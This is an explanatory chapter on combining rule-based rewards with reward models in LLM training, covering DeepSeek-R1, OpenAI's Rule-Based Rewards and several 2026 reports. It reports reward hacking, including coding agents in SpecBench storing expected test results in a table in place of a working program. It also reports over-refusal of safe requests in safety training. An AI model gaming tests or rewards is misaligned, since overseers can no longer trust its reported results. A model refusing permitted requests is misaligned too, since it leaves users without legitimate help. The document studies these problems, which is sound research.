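Xia's group combined a rubric and a reward model on the same chat prompts. Developers can also divide the prompts, so that a program scores the answers it can check and a reward model scores the rest. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The company released its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in January. In September, Nature published another version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025).

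### Rules for mathematics and code

The researchers first used rules alone to train a model they named R1-Zero. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only learned to predict text, and skipped the usual stage of imitating good answers. The reward has two parts with equal weight:

reward = accuracy + format

The format part requires the model to put its reasoning between two markers. The accuracy part depends on the task.

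For math problems, the model writes its final answer in a box, and a program compares it with the known answer. In one problem from DeepSeek's data, the model has to find the only positive integer n that makes a certain minimum an integer too. The answer is 12, so a solution earns 1 point for accuracy if it has 12 in the box and 0 otherwise, regardless of the quality of its reasoning.

For coding problems, a program runs the model's code against a set of tests. In one problem, the code receives a string of letters and a number k. It must count the substrings in which every letter present appears exactly k times and neighbouring letters are at most two places apart in the alphabet. For "igigee" and k = 2, the correct output is 3: "igig", "ee" and the whole string. Some tests use very long strings, so that slow code runs out of time.

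The contest sites do not publish their tests, so the researchers had an earlier DeepSeek model write programs that generate test inputs, which made even this hand-designed score partly dependent on a language model. They then used known correct submissions to remove invalid tests, and kept the tests that caught known wrong submissions.

GRPO compares 16 answers to each question. Suppose all 16 earn 1 point for the right format and four earn another point for being correct. The mean reward is then 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each correct answer counts as +1.73 and each wrong one as −0.58. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

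Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to check and revise its work, though no rule directly rewarded this. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common.

The need for a check also limited what the models practised. DeepSeek's data for reasoning included 26,000 mathematics questions, but no proofs.

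### The case against a reward model for reasoning

Guo and colleagues say they used no neural reward model on reasoning tasks because they had observed policies hacking such models in large-scale training, and because retraining the reward model to keep up would take a lot of computing and complicate the process. The January version stated more tentatively that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking", according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). That version also rejected process reward models, which score each step of a solution, partly because it is hard to define a step or judge whether an intermediate one is correct.

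The KL penalty would have done little to stop R1-Zero from moving far from its starting point. Its coefficient was only 0.001, and the researchers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Such movement is risky with a reward model, which may score unfamiliar text inaccurately, but a rule that checks whether the answer is 12 works equally well on that text.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, adds that a rule is a known computation, so developers can work out what it pushes the model towards. It also describes such rewards as instant and nearly free, but DeepSeek's checks tended to be slow, so the researchers scheduled them alongside other work. They did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took too long.

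### A formula for readable reasoning

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions. For DeepSeek-R1, the researchers went back to V3-Base and trained it to imitate a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. They then applied the same rules as before, plus a new term:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

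If 850 of the 1,000 words in a chain of reasoning are in the target language, the training program adds a reward of 0.85 to the others.

The researchers tested this term on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without it, the model mixed languages more and more as training continued. Adding it kept the language consistent and left accuracy in mathematics about the same, but slightly lowered results in coding. The researchers accepted this loss because people prefer reasoning they can read. They could measure language mixing with a formula, so they did not need comparisons to teach the model this preference.

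How GRPO compares answers may explain part of the drop in performance. If a correct answer earns 1 point, it scores higher than a wrong answer written in a single language, even if it mixes languages. But when all 16 answers to a question are correct, they differ only in their language scores, so easy questions train the model only for language consistency.

### Four hundred steps with reward models

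Next, the researchers collected about 600,000 correct reasoning samples and 200,000 samples of other work, such as writing and translation, and trained V3-Base to imitate them. A final stage of reinforcement learning used rules to score answers to reasoning prompts and two reward models to score answers to general ones.

The researchers trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chat model, picked the better answer in each pair, so any human preferences in the data came indirectly, through that model. It judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference. They also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected answers similar overall, which should reduce the bias towards length found in the 2020 summaries. The reward model scored only the final answer, not the reasoning before it.

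The safety model was trained on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. It scored the reasoning as well as the final answer, since the reasoning could contain harmful material even if the answer did not. One of the two reward models scored the answers to each general prompt.

This stage lasted 1,700 steps but used the general prompts and their reward models only in the last 400. Guo and colleagues found that more steps with the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* shows a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance fell on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site.

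That run shows that training on the reward model hurt coding, but not that answers to general prompts got worse. Coding could also have declined because the training shifted the model towards other tasks. Asking people to compare answers from early and late in training to the same general prompts would have been a more direct test.

These are the results after each stage. AIME and LiveCodeBench, a coding test, have answers that a program can check, while language models judge the other two benchmarks:

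| Stage | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (rules only) | 77.9 | 50.0 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| Imitation of readable examples | 59.0 | 57.5 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Rules and the language reward | 74.0 | 63.5 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Imitation of 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 64.6 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| Final stage, with reward models | 79.8 | 65.9 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Training with rules and the language reward raised the AIME score by 15 points but lowered the Arena-Hard score by 4. In the final stage, AIME rose by less than 2 points, while AlpacaEval rose by 25 and Arena-Hard by 17. This fits the use of rules for checkable answers and reward models for the rest. However, the final stage began with 1,300 steps without the reward models, and the table does not separate the effect of those steps from that of the reward models.

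The Arena-Hard result needs some caution too. DeepSeek-V3 chose the better answer in each training pair using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so the reward model may have learned to score answers the way that benchmark's judge does. But human voters also liked DeepSeek-R1, which shared first place on Chatbot Arena a week after its release, in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting.

### OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards

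Developers can also apply a hand-designed score and a reward model to the same answer, as in the mixture of signals used to train the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI had done this earlier, in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They wanted a chatbot to decline harmful requests briefly and without lecturing, but to answer harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process.

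Human comparisons had proved hard to get right. After training on the first batch, the language model refused every safe request in the researchers' test set. Only a third of the data for safe requests had included a refusal as a bad example, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers had to add more of these examples by hand.

Their alternative starts from written propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgmental language". A language model estimates the probability that each is true. The program also combines these into probabilities for five classes of reply, from ideal to disallowed. The total reward is

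R_total = R_rm + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where R_rm is the score from a reward model fitted to human comparisons of helpfulness, each φ is one of the probabilities, and each w is its weight. There are 18 to 23 weights, depending on whether the model should comply, refuse firmly or decline with sympathy.

To fit the weights, the researchers had a language model write four replies to each prompt, ranging from ideal to unacceptable. The written rules determine the ranking, and the program adjusts the weights to reduce

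loss = max(0, 1 + R_worse − R_better)

The loss is zero once the better reply scores at least 1 point higher than the other. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. These weights are fitted to a ranking that follows from the researchers' rules, whereas the editor's were fitted to readers' choices.

The group also tried weights set by hand, which make the sum easier to follow. An ideal reply gets 1, an acceptable one with flaws in style gets 1/3, an unacceptable or illogical one gets −1/3, and disallowed content gets −1. Suppose a user asks for malware, and the grader is 90% sure that a brief refusal is ideal and 10% sure that it has a flaw in style. The rules then give it 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.93. With invented scores from the reward model, three replies compare as follows:

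| Reply | Reward model | Rules | Total | Total with weights doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief apology and refusal | 1.0 | 0.93 | 1.93 | 2.87 |
| Rambling refusal | 1.2 | 0.33 | 1.53 | 1.87 |
| The malware | 2.5 | −1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

The reward model alone ranks the malware reply first, because it was trained only on helpfulness. Adding the rules corrects the order, but the malware reply scores only 0.03 below the rambling refusal. Doubling the weights puts at least 1 point between each reply and the next, and the loss falls to zero. In the real experiments, weights set by hand generally caused more unnecessary refusals than fitted weights.

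Members of the research team then judged replies from three trained models without knowing which model had written them:

| Training data or reward | Free of disallowed content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules removed more than half of the disallowed replies and caused few extra refusals. Human safety data removed all of them, but the model then refused about one safe request in seven. Mu and colleagues favour the rules, which score 97.1 against 91.7 on a combined measure that treats the two errors as equally serious. A developer who worries more about harmful replies could reasonably prefer the human data. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, an automatic check found disallowed content in about 4% of replies from the model trained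 with rules and 0.2% from the one trained with human safety data.

The researchers needed only 518 replies labelled by people, which they used to refine the grader's prompts. The method also needed a strong grader. The largest model judged 93.6% of the propositions correctly, compared with 43.8% for the smallest. Mu's group expect rules to be harder to write for subjective tasks such as essays. They suggest a rule could forbid slang while human comparisons cover overall coherence.

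According to The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI says the method has been part of its safety training since the launch of GPT-4.

### Mixtures in 2026

Several technical reports from 2026 describe a similar division. *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that works with text and images, trained using exact matching for questions with one correct answer and a judge model only where no such check exists, as in questions about long documents. The report gives the same reason as DeepSeek, that policies learn to exploit judges. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training without a reward model, which was possible because a program could check the answer to every prompt in the dataset.

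*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) divides the scoring more finely. Rules score logic, code and instruction following, but a model checks answers in science and mathematics. In a test of 450 training steps, this model did 2.0% better on average than a standard program for comparing mathematical answers, perhaps because it recognised more ways of writing the same result. For prompts without a checkable answer, a reward model fitted to preference pairs compares each response with a fixed reference. Research reports are scored with a rubric.

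*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the kind of reward model used for R1 with a combination of rubrics and a judge that reasons before it scores. The policy itself is the judge, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles. DeepSeek reports that this approach needs only a small set of human annotations and gives robust scores. However, as with self-rewarding language models, a blind spot in the policy could affect both the answers and their scores. DeepSeek also now trains a specialist model for each field, then trains a single model to imitate them, rather than mixing all the rewards in one final run.

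Some requests mix checkable and subjective requirements. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, built a scoring system in which, unlike in the weighted checklists of 2025, no amount of style can make up for a broken rule. A judge gives each hard rule 0 or 1, running code when a requirement is countable, and marks each quality from 0 to 100. The reward is

reward = number of hard rules met + average quality mark / 101

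The second term is always below 1. With two rules, for example, a plain answer that meets both and averages 40 for quality earns 2.40, while a perfectly written one that breaks a rule earns 1.99.

Policies trained with this system did better on average than those trained with larger rubric-based reward models that compare answers in pairs. Training with the larger model that predicted preferences most accurately made the policy worse at following instructions, even though its responses included statements that it had followed them.

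### Gaming the tests

Policies can hack rule-based rewards too. A test suite covers only some of the ways that software can fail, so a coding model can learn to pass the tests without solving the task.

*SpecBench* (2026) measures this on 30 large programming tasks, from file parsers to operating system kernels. AI agents develop the software from a written specification, with access to tests of individual features. The agents passed these visible tests at uniformly high rates, but the software often fell short of the specification. In some cases, the features worked separately but not together. In others, an agent had stored the expected test results in a table instead of writing the program. The gap between test results and the quality of the software was larger for weaker models.

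Some of that gap may come from honest mistakes. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that code can pass visible tests and fail hidden ones without any attempt to cheat. It therefore uses a separate model to read each solution along with both sets of tests, and counts only confirmed cases of cheating. It divides these by the number of solutions that passed the visible tests, so if 60 of 100 solutions pass and 12 of those cheat, the rate is 20%. Dividing by all solutions would give a model that failed every test a cheating rate of zero.
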